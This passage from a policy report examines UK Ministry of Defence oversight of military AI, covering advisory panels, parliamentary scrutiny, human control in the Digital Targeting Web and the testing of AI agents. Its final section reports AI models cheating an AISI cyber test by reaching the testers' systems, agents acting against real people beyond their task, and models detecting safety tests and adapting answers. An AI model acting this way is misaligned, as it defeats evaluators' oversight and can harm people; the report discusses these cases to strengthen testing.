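The MOD's leaders announced the AI Expert Advisory Group in a June 2026 letter to staff, and said it would build on the panel's work. Drone Wars UK describes the group as the panel's replacement. The group had not met by mid-November, so neither body had met for over eleven months. During that time the MOD launched Taskforce RAID, which could deliver its first planning agents before the group has given any advice.

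The MOD does not appear to have published the group's terms of reference or membership, or to have said why it closed the panel. In August 2026 its web page still described the panel in the present tense and did not mention a successor. Drone Wars UK remarked that the MOD apparently preferred experts to ethics. That is a lot to infer from a name, since the old panel also had many experts, but the MOD has published little that would disprove it.

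There may be an ordinary explanation. Defence Reform left the panel without a permanent chair, and an ethics panel might struggle to answer the security and engineering questions that AI agents raise. A group with a broader remit could be an improvement, but it would be a step backwards if its main job turned out to be advising the MOD on how to adopt AI more quickly.

### What the Lords asked for

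Parliament's fullest examination of military AI came from a House of Lords committee set up for a single inquiry into AI in weapon systems. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. One of its main conclusions was that Parliament should have a bigger role in decisions about autonomous weapons (UK Parliament, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, 2023). The Government responded to the detailed recommendations in February 2024.

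| What the committee recommended | How the government replied |
|---|---|
| Publish the ethics panel's terms of reference, members, agendas and minutes, and an annual transparency report | Promised the terms, members and minutes; was "examining options" for regular reports |
| Extend the panel's remit to AI in weapons and armed conflict | Said the existing terms already covered this |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Made no commitment, because AI is hard to separate from the cost of larger programmes |
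| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Give Parliament enough time and information to examine AI policy | Agreed on the importance of accountability; promised "suitable information" on secret programmes |
| Show Parliament that weapon reviews work for systems that keep learning | Described the review process and promised to be transparent about it |
| Train operators to understand autonomous weapons and override them | Agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
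| Lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command and control | Promised human political control of British nuclear weapons, but did not take up the ban |

The clearest gain was the publication of the panel's minutes. The original terms of reference had ruled this out, but the MOD put the minutes online after the Lords report, and in February 2025 Lincoln told members that publication was now routine. The published minutes still have gaps. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for April of that year, officials redacted the start of a comment about an international summit but kept the end, which says that the individual panels and workshops "were interesting and useful". The redacted words may have been undiplomatic, but they are unlikely to have contained a military secret.

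The government was less willing to accept a recommendation that would have given Parliament a standard to judge it by. It refused to define autonomous weapons because campaigners might use the definition as the starting point for a treaty. It also feared that a ban could cover systems that were technically capable of acting alone, even if the armed forces prevented them from doing so. These concerns are understandable for a negotiator, but without a definition, MPs who ask how many autonomous weapons Britain has can expect the government to dispute what the term means rather than give a number.

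In the Lords debate of April 2024, the defence minister Lord Minto said the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024). Two years later, the MOD's leaders were asking staff to "be bold". The committee had finished its work long before then, and no other committee was specifically responsible for following up its recommendations.

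### The Commons wanted more speed

The Commons Defence Committee is permanent, so it can return to a subject. Its main contribution on AI is *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the product of an inquiry that began in December 2023. Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the sub-committee responsible, told MPs that it had not focused on ethics, because the Lords had already covered the subject (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025).

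The committee complained that the MOD was too slow. It found "pockets of excellence", according to Computer Weekly, but thought the department still treated AI as a "novelty or a niche interest". It suggested that the MOD check whether the UK had enough of the resources military AI needs, including computing power, secure cloud services, semiconductors and access to the most advanced models. In Wired-GOV's *Defence Committee* (2025), Lewell-Buck said that the UK "must move fast to avoid falling behind".

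The government's reply appeared in April 2025 (Defence Committee, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). Later policy has largely followed the committee's position on speed, with new money for AI and a taskforce to deliver it. But six months after the reply, the RAISOs still named the shortage of qualified people as their biggest challenge.

The division of labour between the two Houses made sense at the time, but both reports came too early to assess whether JSP 936 worked or to examine the planning agents that the MOD began to buy in 2026. The Lords reported almost a year before JSP 936 came out, and the Defence Committee reported two months after it.

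In 2026 MPs and peers discussed military AI mostly as part of broader work. Knighton answered questions from a Lords committee about the Strategic Defence Review, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined AI regulation in general. In July General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who helped write the review, told the Defence Committee about the Digital Targeting Web. He could explain its purpose, but MPs would need test results to judge whether it worked. No committee appears to have opened an inquiry into how the MOD approves AI.

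### What MPs and auditors can see

A Commons select committee can send for people and papers, but this power is weak against the government. The committee cannot order a minister to attend, although ministers nearly always come when asked. Civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and can withhold information on national security grounds. If the MOD refuses to hand over a document, the committee needs a vote of the whole House to demand it, and the government usually has a majority there.

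Parliament asked how much the MOD spends on AI, for example, but did not get a figure. The MOD compared calculating this to working out how much of a smartphone's price pays for its AI. That is a fair objection to giving a single total, but in summer 2026 the department listed four AI investments worth £300 million in the Defence Investment Plan. If it reported its actual spending on each one every year, MPs could at least see which were late or over budget.

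Secrecy was not the MOD's reason for refusing to provide those figures. When secrecy applies, the MOD decides for itself what information is "suitable" to share. It gave the Lords committee closed briefings during the inquiry, so it can share sensitive material with parliamentarians when it chooses. But a committee that learns of a dangerous fault in a closed briefing cannot simply publish it. The Intelligence and Security Committee has stronger rights to see secret papers, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies.

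The NAO is in a better position. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, decides what to examine. Under the National Audit Act 1983, the auditors can see any document the MOD holds that they reasonably need. They may examine whether the department uses its resources economically, efficiently and effectively, but may not question the merits of its policy objectives. They could therefore investigate whether the approval chain works, but not whether Britain should use AI in its targeting system.

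An audit of the approval chain would not need a new law or a minister's permission. The auditors could choose a sample of the MOD's 400 or more AI projects, ask for each ethical risk assessment and check who approved it. They would have to study the projects as a group, because a prototype as cheap as Project Strong would rarely justify its own investigation. The Commons Public Accounts Committee could then question the MOD's permanent secretary about the results.

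The auditors' right of access covers documents that the MOD holds or controls, so they might not be able to see a supplier's own test records unless the contract allows it. They would also need outside experts to judge whether an agent had been tested properly, and would have to leave secret details out of the published report.

### Four tests of independence

The independence of a scrutineer depends on who appoints it, who sets its agenda, what it sees and what it can publish.

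| Body | Who appoints it | Who sets the agenda | What it sees | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Advisory Panel | The MOD, by invitation | MOD officials | Draft policies, presentations and some case studies | Minutes, which the MOD writes and edits |
| AI Expert Advisory Group | Not public | Not public | Not public | Nothing so far |
| Commons Defence Committee | MPs | The committee | What the MOD provides, and evidence from others | Reports and most of its evidence |
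| National Audit Office | The Crown appoints its head after a Commons vote | Its head | Documents that the MOD holds | Reports, without secret material |

The old panel failed all four tests to some degree, though it came closest to passing the one on publication. The Defence Committee's main weakness is its limited access to information. The NAO does best overall, but it has to cover the whole of government and cannot monitor military AI continuously. The new group could provide continuous monitoring if the MOD gave it suitable terms.

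The MOD invited some of its critics onto its advisory panel, but a department that appoints members can remove them just as easily. Another government advisory board, at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, recruited its members through the standard public appointments process. One of them told The Record that the members' diverse backgrounds and expertise had helped make the centre independent. The government still closed the board at short notice in 2023 and replaced it with a pool of experts whom officials could contact when they wanted advice. Members of the new group would therefore need fixed terms as well as open competition for places.

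They would also need a chair from outside the MOD. The Government Digital Service (GDS) already has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel with an independent chair and 14 external members, which first met in March 2026. Ministers and senior officials attend its meetings, so a panel with an outside chair can still meet the people it advises.

The DAU wrote the policies that the panel reviewed and also supplied the evidence for the reviews. Giving the panel two or three staff who answer to an independent chair would solve this. Members should also be able to call in any project for review, even one rated low risk, because a team that has underestimated its agent's risk will not put it forward.

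Members of the new group should have security clearance and a right to see risk assessments, test results and incident reports. For an AI agent, they should also see how often its human supervisors reject its proposals. In 2024 the government told the Lords that it was considering whether independent experts could look at sensitive cases. In February 2025 a DAU official told the panel that it would see an analysis of the RAISOs' annual statements at its next meeting. The MOD published its analysis that October, but the minutes of the December meeting do not mention it.

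The group should publish its own annual report. The MOD could remove military secrets from it but not criticism, and would have to publish a reply. Officials may object that they will be less frank with a group that can publish its opinions. That is a real drawback, but the MOD could avoid it by keeping a separate private panel for advice. It should not count that panel as outside scrutiny, as it did when it assured the Lords that Britain had an "independent expert panel" on AI ethics in defence.

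## Who controls AI that helps to choose targets

An outside panel with the power to review any project would probably start with the Digital Targeting Web. The MOD wants the system to find targets and match them with weapons much faster than staff can today. Officers will still approve attacks, at least in most cases, but software will increasingly determine which targets they see, in what order, and how long they have to consider each one.

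### How the armed forces choose a target

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes targeting as a cycle that runs from ministers down to the front line. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Ministers and senior commanders decide what a campaign should achieve. Staff then decide which enemy units, sites or networks to act against and how, for example with a missile, a jammer or a cyber operation. After the action, analysts judge whether it worked, and the cycle begins again.

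A Targeting and Effects Directive defines who or what British forces may target and who may make which decisions. Rules of engagement cover when they may use force, and a no-strike list names places they must not attack. If an attack might kill civilians, staff must estimate and reduce that risk, and someone with the right authority must accept the remaining risk. Ministers and senior officials make the most sensitive decisions themselves.

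The time available for checking varies. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate a target days or weeks ahead, while in dynamic targeting they deal with one that appears during operations and may soon move. The MOD wants the web to increase dynamic strikes in particular, which leave the least time for checking.

The Army has good reason to use AI to help find targets. Its head wants a British brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger force spread over thousands of square kilometres. Tollast and colleagues estimate that such a force would have at least 40 headquarters to find, and one such army recently had 170 drone crews as well. Radars, guns and supply depots could bring the total to thousands of targets, many of them moving, which is more than staff could track by hand.

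### What the web links, and when it is due

The web will connect many existing and new systems, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs MPs and peers. Some are "sensors", such as radars and drones, and some are "effectors", such as jets and artillery. "Deciders" analyse the information from the sensors and choose a response. The Navy and RAF have their own digital projects that will feed into the web.

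The Army's contribution is Project Asgard, which the MOD announced in October 2024. The department's aim, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, is to give personnel "rapid targeting and decision-support" using AI and new communications networks. The Army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 and plans to keep upgrading it beyond 2026. POST gives no separate cost for Asgard.

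*The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (UK government, 2026), written for possible suppliers, gives the fullest public account of what the AI will do. The software must identify targets automatically from all available sources and present them to staff. In one scenario it also ranks them by risk and recommends what to do, while human operators "validate" the results. It redirects surveillance drones without human input. Where it sends them affects what the commander finds out and whether anyone takes a second look at a doubtful target.

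In 2025 the government announced £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, and the later Defence Investment Plan set aside £1.8 billion. Ministers promised a basic working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. The people running it aim to improve the speed, scale and precision of targeting by 2030. In RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson pointed out in 2025 that the web's teams would have no dedicated funding until 2027 and that nobody had set measurable outcomes. By November 2026 Sylvia was more positive. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, he found strong foundations but still wanted the MOD to test the connections at a realistic scale.

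Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the project's results, the National Armaments Director's group for the technology, and the Army, Navy and RAF each for their own targeting. Sylvia and Thomson described the command's role as orchestrating the others, with "limited authority to compel" them. If the MOD wanted one rule on human approval across the whole web, the command might have to persuade each service to adopt it, although Knighton's Military Strategic Headquarters could order them to.

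### Where people decide in an attack on a base

POST illustrates the web with an imaginary drone attack on a British base on an island. The table follows the attack and marks each point where a person makes a decision.

| What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A Royal Navy ship's sensor detects several enemy drones | Nobody; the sensor works automatically |
| The ship destroys some of the drones | Not specified; the crew might fire, or might have switched its defences to automatic |
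| Digital systems send a preliminary identification of the threat to a nearby headquarters | Nobody; the transfer is automatic |
| The headquarters confirms that the remaining drones are a threat | **A person** |
| The headquarters orders a nearby RAF jet to shoot them down | **A person** |
| The jet attacks | Presumably the pilot, under the rules of engagement |
| Ground forces at the base track the drones and prepare its air defences | **People at the base** |

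Automation is easy to justify in this case because the drones have no crew, they are heading for a military base, and a slow response could get people killed. POST explained in an earlier briefing that armed forces have used automatic air defences for over 20 years, and Britain's Phalanx system is one example. The most valuable human decision is the one at the headquarters, because someone there might realise that one of the "drones" is a friendly aircraft. To do that, they would need to see more than the software's label.

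In POST's other example, a radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is near enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches it with the best weapon nearby. POST does not mention anyone approving the shot. It may have left this out for brevity, because elsewhere it describes the web as supporting human decisions.

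Tollast and colleagues describe a case in which a satellite detects something, then a drone investigates it and immediately sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involvement in between. Even if soldiers still loaded and fired the gun, they would have only the coordinates, so they could not judge whether the object was a tank, a decoy or a tractor.

### "Human by exception"

In March 2026 the MOD's targeting team presented its principles to suppliers at an industry day. Tollast and colleagues quote one from the slides, "automation by default, human by exception". Another was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

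Much depends on what the team wants to automate. Few people would object to automating the copying of data between networks, which staff often do slowly and badly. But the principle as quoted doesn't distinguish between forwarding a photograph and approving an attack. If it covered attacks, the system would go ahead unless somebody intervened, so an officer who was distracted or had a broken radio link would approve the strike by doing nothing.

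The MOD's written requirements are more cautious, but they should be clearer. The UK government tells suppliers that humans need to remain in the loop, which normally means that a person approves each attack. But the same sentence continues "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which literally means that the machine decides and the humans assist. The intended meaning is almost certainly the opposite, since the same page describes human operators checking the AI's output, but contracts should state this explicitly so that suppliers don't have to infer it.

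Tollast and colleagues argued that the principle on tempo misunderstands safeguards, which slow a process because they add steps to it. This is right about any check that staff carry out during an attack. For example, a lawyer may need an hour to decide whether a building is still a hospital, and the attack should wait for that decision.

The criticism goes slightly too far, because some checks save time later. If lawyers settle in advance which types of target a commander may attack, the commander can ask them fewer questions in battle. Software can also compare a target with the no-strike list almost instantly. A promise to do as much checking as possible beforehand would have been easier to defend. Instead, the team wrote that safeguards "must" add speed, which gave suppliers a reason to drop any safeguard that can't.

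That risk is greater because some of the people who will use the web already doubt safeguards. Several practitioners told the RUSI researchers that Britain's enemies ignore such rules, so it would be dangerous to let the rules slow British forces down. Policy officials instead spoke of increasing speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". UK Defence Journal noted that four technology companies, including Thales and Leonardo, supported the research. Suppliers would have little obvious reason to want a paper that criticises the pressure for speed, although RUSI says it keeps its independence.

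### What "context-appropriate" allows

The MOD's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording lets the department treat a ship's automatic gun differently from a drone over a city. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but it is hard to tell what the policy rules out.

Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said in the summer of 2026 that there must always be a human in the loop. But he added that the armed forces needed to be able to remove that person in some situations, since their adversaries would have no such scruples. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, which carried his remarks, also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Other NATO countries were considering similar changes, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use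 of AI in war* (2026).

Carns insisted that this was consistent with government policy, and it may well be. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, a drone that chooses and attacks its own target is not fully autonomous as long as the MOD considers the human involvement appropriate. In some contexts, the MOD might consider it enough that a person launched the drone. The assurance to the UN therefore rules out very little until the MOD explains what human involvement each context requires.

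There is a serious military case for the exception Carns wanted. Enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that has to wait for permission is then useless. But jamming can also confuse the drone. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials gave the Financial Times another theory, that the drones had been aiming for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves. Nobody has established which is correct, but commanders most want a drone to act alone in the same conditions that make it most likely to be wrong.

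The people setting the context may also be quite junior. In the wars of the past two decades, ministers and senior officials grew used to following individual strikes closely. Tollast and colleagues argue that they could not do so in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, and that mid-level or even junior commanders would have to authorise most of them. Ministers would still take the blame in public. The researchers advise ministers either to get used to this or to set more precise limits in advance.

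Precise limits would be better, and the digital targeting web makes them more practical. A minister could decide that software may attack incoming missiles without approval, that it may attack armoured vehicles without approval only in a defined area with no civilians, and that an officer of a named rank must approve every attack on a building. Engineers could then write those limits into the system. Setting such limits would also answer much of what the campaign group Article 36 has asked the government about its standard.

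### The talks at the UN

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so the 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November 2026 could not adopt one if other members objected.

Britain has told the UN that no state should develop or deploy fully autonomous weapons, but it has also called a treaty against them a threat to its defence interests. These positions are compatible because the British definition of such weapons depends on what human involvement is appropriate, which each country currently judges for itself. Britain can therefore condemn fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything it might want to use. A treaty would replace each country's judgement with a common standard.

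International law already limits what British forces may do, but experts told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans taking people out of targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put existing law on responsibility and the protection of civilians under significant pressure.

A treaty would in any case not cover most of the Digital Targeting Web, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets themselves. People will mostly use the web's software for advice and then make the decisions. For such software, British law and practice matter more than anything agreed at the UN.

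### Weapon reviews and software that only advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the main legal check on new weapons. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In Britain, military lawyers at the MOD's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews at several stages of a purchase. The treaty does not oblige states to publish the results, and the MOD does not normally publish them.

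Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the lawyers have dealt with AI. The House of Lords committee on AI in weapons wanted proof that reviews work for systems that keep learning, but was given only a description of the review process.

An armed drone that picks its own targets clearly needs a review, but it is less clear whether a program that recommends targets does. A project team could argue that the program is not a weapon because it fires nothing. But the treaty also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare, without defining either, and software that changes how an army finds, ranks and attacks thousands of targets could reasonably count as part of a new method. JSP 936 would apply whether or not the program needs a review, but its ethical risk assessment does not replace a lawyer's decision on whether a use is legal.

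Autonomous weapons and software that advises on targets may use the same model to recognise a tank, but they differ in when a person exercises judgement. With an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand where it may go, for how long and what it may attack, and the danger is that it will meet something they did not foresee. With advisory software, a person decides after the software makes a suggestion, and may simply agree with it. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, told Parliament that AI in targeting can challenge the law of war even when it does not automate the killing.

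The law requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that this requires human judgement. An officer who approves a software recommendation without being able to examine it may not have met that duty. A review of advisory software should therefore cover the interface, staffing and time allowed for decisions, as well as the model.

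A single setting could also be the only difference between software that advises and software that attacks. If the software can already find a target, choose a weapon and send the order, removing the approval step turns it into an autonomous weapon. Carns wanted to be able to remove that step. Lawyers should therefore review any part of the web that has such a setting as if someone will one day use it, because they would have no time for a second review during a war.

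Weapon reviews are also a poor fit for the web, because they suit products that the MOD buys once, such as missiles. The web is a collection of services that will change continually, and RUSI's researchers stress that it has no end point. Lawyers might approve a radar, a drone, a database and a gun separately without considering what happens when software connects them. It would make more sense to review each new route from sensor to weapon, and to repeat the review whenever an update removes a human decision from that route.

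### What is known about Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is now the standard example of what can go wrong with AI targeting, although the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

| How firm it is | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Established | The strike hit the school, and most of the dead were children. US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, to help choose targets during the war. |
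| Reported by journalists | Staff reassessed more than a thousand possible targets in days. Some expected Maven to flag outdated information. |
| Alleged or assumed | AI picked out the school, or wrongly identified it as a military building. |

Tollast and colleagues note that human error has been blamed. They also find it hard to separate the civilian deaths in the war from the Pentagon's decision to cut the offices that worked on protecting civilians. An army using the same software might have caught the mistake if it had kept those offices.

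If the journalists' account is right, the failure was in how work was divided between people and software. Staff who believe a system checks the age of its information have less reason to check it themselves. If the system does not check it either, nobody does, yet every target still appears to have passed two checks. A recent satellite image should have shown the wall between the school and the military site, but someone had to ask for the image and have time to look at it.

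The pace of the campaign made this harder. By some accounts, US forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or more than one a minute. Staff had collected many of the targets over years, so this pace does not mean that each one got less than a minute's thought. But an entry can look well researched only because it is old. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics raised the same concern about human checks falling behind (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

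Britain could easily guard against this mistake. The MOD has asked the web's suppliers for "policy-as-code", rules that the software itself enforces. One such rule could give every target an expiry date and block any attack on an expired target until a person had looked at a new image. This would slow some strikes, so it would be a good test of whether the targeting team expects every safeguard to add speed.

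### How to tell whether human control is real

The MOD can truthfully report that a person approves every strike even if that person does almost nothing. Three measurements would show whether this is happening.

**Time per decision.** Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. How much room that leaves for human control depends on how many people check the targets. Spending ten minutes on each would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. With three people on duty at all times, each target would get less than 90 seconds. The MOD could set a minimum checking time for each type of target and staff its headquarters to match.

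If targeting software gets 2% of its targets wrong and staff reject only one target in a thousand, they are catching at most one mistake in 20. But nobody knows the true error rate during a war, so a low rejection rate could also mean that the software is very good. Exercises can settle this, because the organisers can secretly add false targets, such as decoys, outdated entries and buildings full of civilians, and count how many the staff reject. If the staff reject 20 out of 50, they have caught 40% of the errors. At that rate, with software that is wrong 2% of the time, they would let through about 12 bad targets in every thousand.

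Officers need to be able to reject or postpone a strike as easily as they approve it, to see the evidence behind a recommendation, and to do both without harming their careers. An officer who can approve a target with one click but has to write a report to reject it will tend to approve. So will one whose commander judges the team by the number of targets it processes, and the MOD's slides for suppliers included a goal in the form "XX targets in XX time". Interviews after an exercise would show whether officers felt able to disagree with a recommendation.

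Most of this information should be easy to collect. The UK government wants the web to keep permanent audit trails, and has asked suppliers how to produce a reliable record of each decision. This could include when a target appeared on the screen, what the officer looked at and when they responded. Sylvia and Thomson expect NATO's large Steadfast Defender exercise in 2027 to be the web's first major test. The MOD could plant false targets during the exercise and give the results to the Defence Committee before British forces rely on the web in a war.

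## Who is able to test an AI agent before it is used

Hiding false targets in an exercise requires people who know how to design the test and interpret the results, and the MOD has few of them. Some specialists think this shortage now matters more than any gap in the rules. If they are right, a stricter JSP 936 would achieve little by itself, because a team that cannot meet the present requirements could not meet tougher ones.

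### Are testers scarcer than rules?

Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) make this case most fully in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, written for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security with support from Imperial College London. Between August and October 2025 they reviewed government guidance and held 15 interviews, mostly with officials and suppliers. They concluded that a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure for assurance was one of the most critical barriers to the spread of AI in defence and security.

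Interviewees called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature", although defence has long experience of testing other dangerous equipment. Part of the problem is that assurance has low status. One official said people saw it as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than rushing to deliver. Some organisations also had nowhere realistic to run tests.

Fifteen interviews are a small sample for judging the whole of defence, especially as they also covered the intelligence agencies and the police. Some of the interviewees sell testing and would gain from a bigger market. But the RAISOs, who had no commercial interest, reported the same shortage of skilled people that October.

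A guest article published by techUK argues that the shortage of testing capacity threatens national independence. Its example is from February 2026, when the US military faced losing access to an Anthropic model that it used across its operations. The military had no adequate substitute and no way of its own to evaluate how the model behaved. Even if Britain ran a model on British computers, it could still have to rely on the supplier's account of what the model does. The article describes the country's public and private testers as "fragmented and under-resourced" for the amount of AI the MOD is buying.

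Testing depends on rules more than this argument suggests. Karner and colleagues found that high-level guidance leaves companies unsure which criteria to assess a system against, and that some organisations have not worked out which risks need which level of assurance. Hiring more testers would not solve this, so the MOD also has to set pass marks, such as the share of planted errors that a planning agent and its supervisors must catch between them.

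### Buying tests from companies

Karner and colleagues want a larger market of independent companies that test AI. They put the industry's contribution to the economy at about £1 billion in 2024, and cite a government estimate of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI are reduced. They suggest worksheets that list the evidence a supplier must produce, certification for testing companies, partnerships lasting several years, and trials of outside testers on low-risk systems. They also propose reviewing wargames played with and without AI assurance, which could show sceptical commanders the value of testing better than written material could.

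The MOD already buys much of its testing. QinetiQ, a British defence company, runs equipment trials at 16 MOD sites. The MOD also has its own Experimentation and Trials Unit for tests in realistic surroundings.

A market for secret work may not be very competitive because testers need security clearance. The MOD could end up using the same few companies, as some police forces told researchers they do when they buy technology. A supplier that pays for its own test can look for a lenient tester. Certification would show that a company's staff are competent, but not that they had the right data or enough time to examine a particular agent.

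One official described a better arrangement, in which the government sets the criteria and thresholds, companies test against them, and the government validates the results. The MOD would have to keep some of its test cases secret, or suppliers would build agents just to pass them. It would still need experts to write those cases, so companies can only ease the shortage of experts.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that AISI help set the requirements for sensitive uses, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the companies that meet them. It acknowledges that this would take AISI beyond its remit as a research body and would need a political decision. For military agents, AISI would also have to work with people who can recognise a good operational plan.

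### What the public testers can do

Five public bodies and partnerships have some of the skills needed to test an AI agent. The fifth in the table, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), is a partnership that the government set up in 2024 with universities and companies.

| Body | Legal basis | Access | Must the MOD use or follow its results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None of its own; part of the Cabinet Office | New models, if the companies agree | No |
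| Dstl | None of its own; an agency of the MOD | Secret data and equipment, through MOD projects | No; it advises those who decide |
| DAIC | None of its own; a unit of the MOD | Models that suppliers enter for testing, and projects that seek its help | No, though some projects must notify it |
| NCSC | Part of GCHQ, which has a statutory function of advising on the protection of information | What organisations show it, and GCHQ's knowledge of threats | No, unless the MOD writes its advice into policy or a contract |
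| LASR | None of its own | Depends on the research project | No |

None of the five bodies can insist on testing a military agent, and the MOD does not have to accept the result if an agent fails their tests. JSP 936 requires a team separate from the developers to check their work, but that team need not come from any of the five.

AISI has the strongest reputation for testing the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and several other countries' institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. AISI's tests cover subjects including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

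The MOD could learn a good deal from this work about the model inside an agent, such as how easily an attacker could get round its safety rules. In December 2025 the UK government said that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That is progress, but a hostile intelligence service could easily spend several hours looking for one. These tests also would not show whether an agent built on the model can plan a medical evacuation.

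AISI has access to models before their release only because companies allow it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a report that, in September 2026, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched new models on 22 September. AISI regained early access after 17 days, when the public had already been using those models for more than two weeks.

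AISI has no legal right of access, which is one of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified. A law could create that right, but it might be hard to enforce because, as the committee also found, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. The committee also noted that nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee's chair that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration, which does not commit it to any of them. Even without a law, the MOD can refuse to buy a model that its testers cannot examine.

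Dstl and the DAIC know less about unreleased commercial models but more about war. According to techUK's article, Dstl has deep expertise in adversarial AI, the study of how an enemy might deceive a model and how to prevent it. In autumn 2025 the DAIC was working out with the armed services and their RAISOs which tests to do in-house and which to buy. Karner and colleagues warn that it is hard to use competitions like the DAIC's AI Model Arena to test AI that is part of a larger system, as an agent always is.

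So each body can gather part of the evidence. AISI can find out whether a model deceives its users, Dstl can find out how an enemy might confuse it, and the NCSC can work out how to contain it. But none of them is permanently responsible for testing the finished agent, with its tools and permissions, before the MOD uses it. Taskforce RAID, which has links to AISI and Dstl, could be the first to bring their work together, but it has not said publicly who will test its planning agents.

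### Why agents are harder to test than classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as "tank" and "lorry", so testers can count its mistakes against known answers. They can't score a plan for a supply convoy this way because it has no single right answer, and a bad plan may look sensible until the convoy is under way.

Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy at each step, that rises to about 90%. Agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so this calculation underestimates success on some tasks, but it shows why good results on individual steps prove little about the whole task. Testers also cannot try every sequence of actions, since an agent that chooses between five actions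 at each of ten steps has almost ten million possible sequences.

An agent's tools also affect the test result. A test with a copy of the Army's stock records will not show what the agent would do with permission to change the real ones. Testers need to give the agent the permissions it will have in service, but in a place where it can do no damage, and this is difficult even for experts. AISI once set up a cyber test wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to cheat by reaching AISI's own testing systems. AISI's security alerts caught the attempt, which did no damage.

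In August 2026 AISI reported a later and more serious incident, in which agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A small project team should not attempt a test on a live military network, since even the state's most experienced testers can lose control of one.

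Groups of agents can fail in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. For example, one agent may treat another's guess as a fact and pass it on to a third. The number of pairs that can exchange messages also grows faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 190 among 20. Jay Bangle, technology chief at the consultancy TPXimpact, told Horton that it can be "genuinely hard to reconstruct what happened" after a failure (*Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Testers of the planning agents that Knighton wants at the Permanent Joint Headquarters will therefore need to test the whole group and keep every message.

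A model may also detect that it is being tested and give the answers its evaluators expect. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from software tools can reveal a test. Military exercises contain many such clues, including invented countries and units that exist only on paper, so an agent that is cautious in an exercise could be less cautious in a war.

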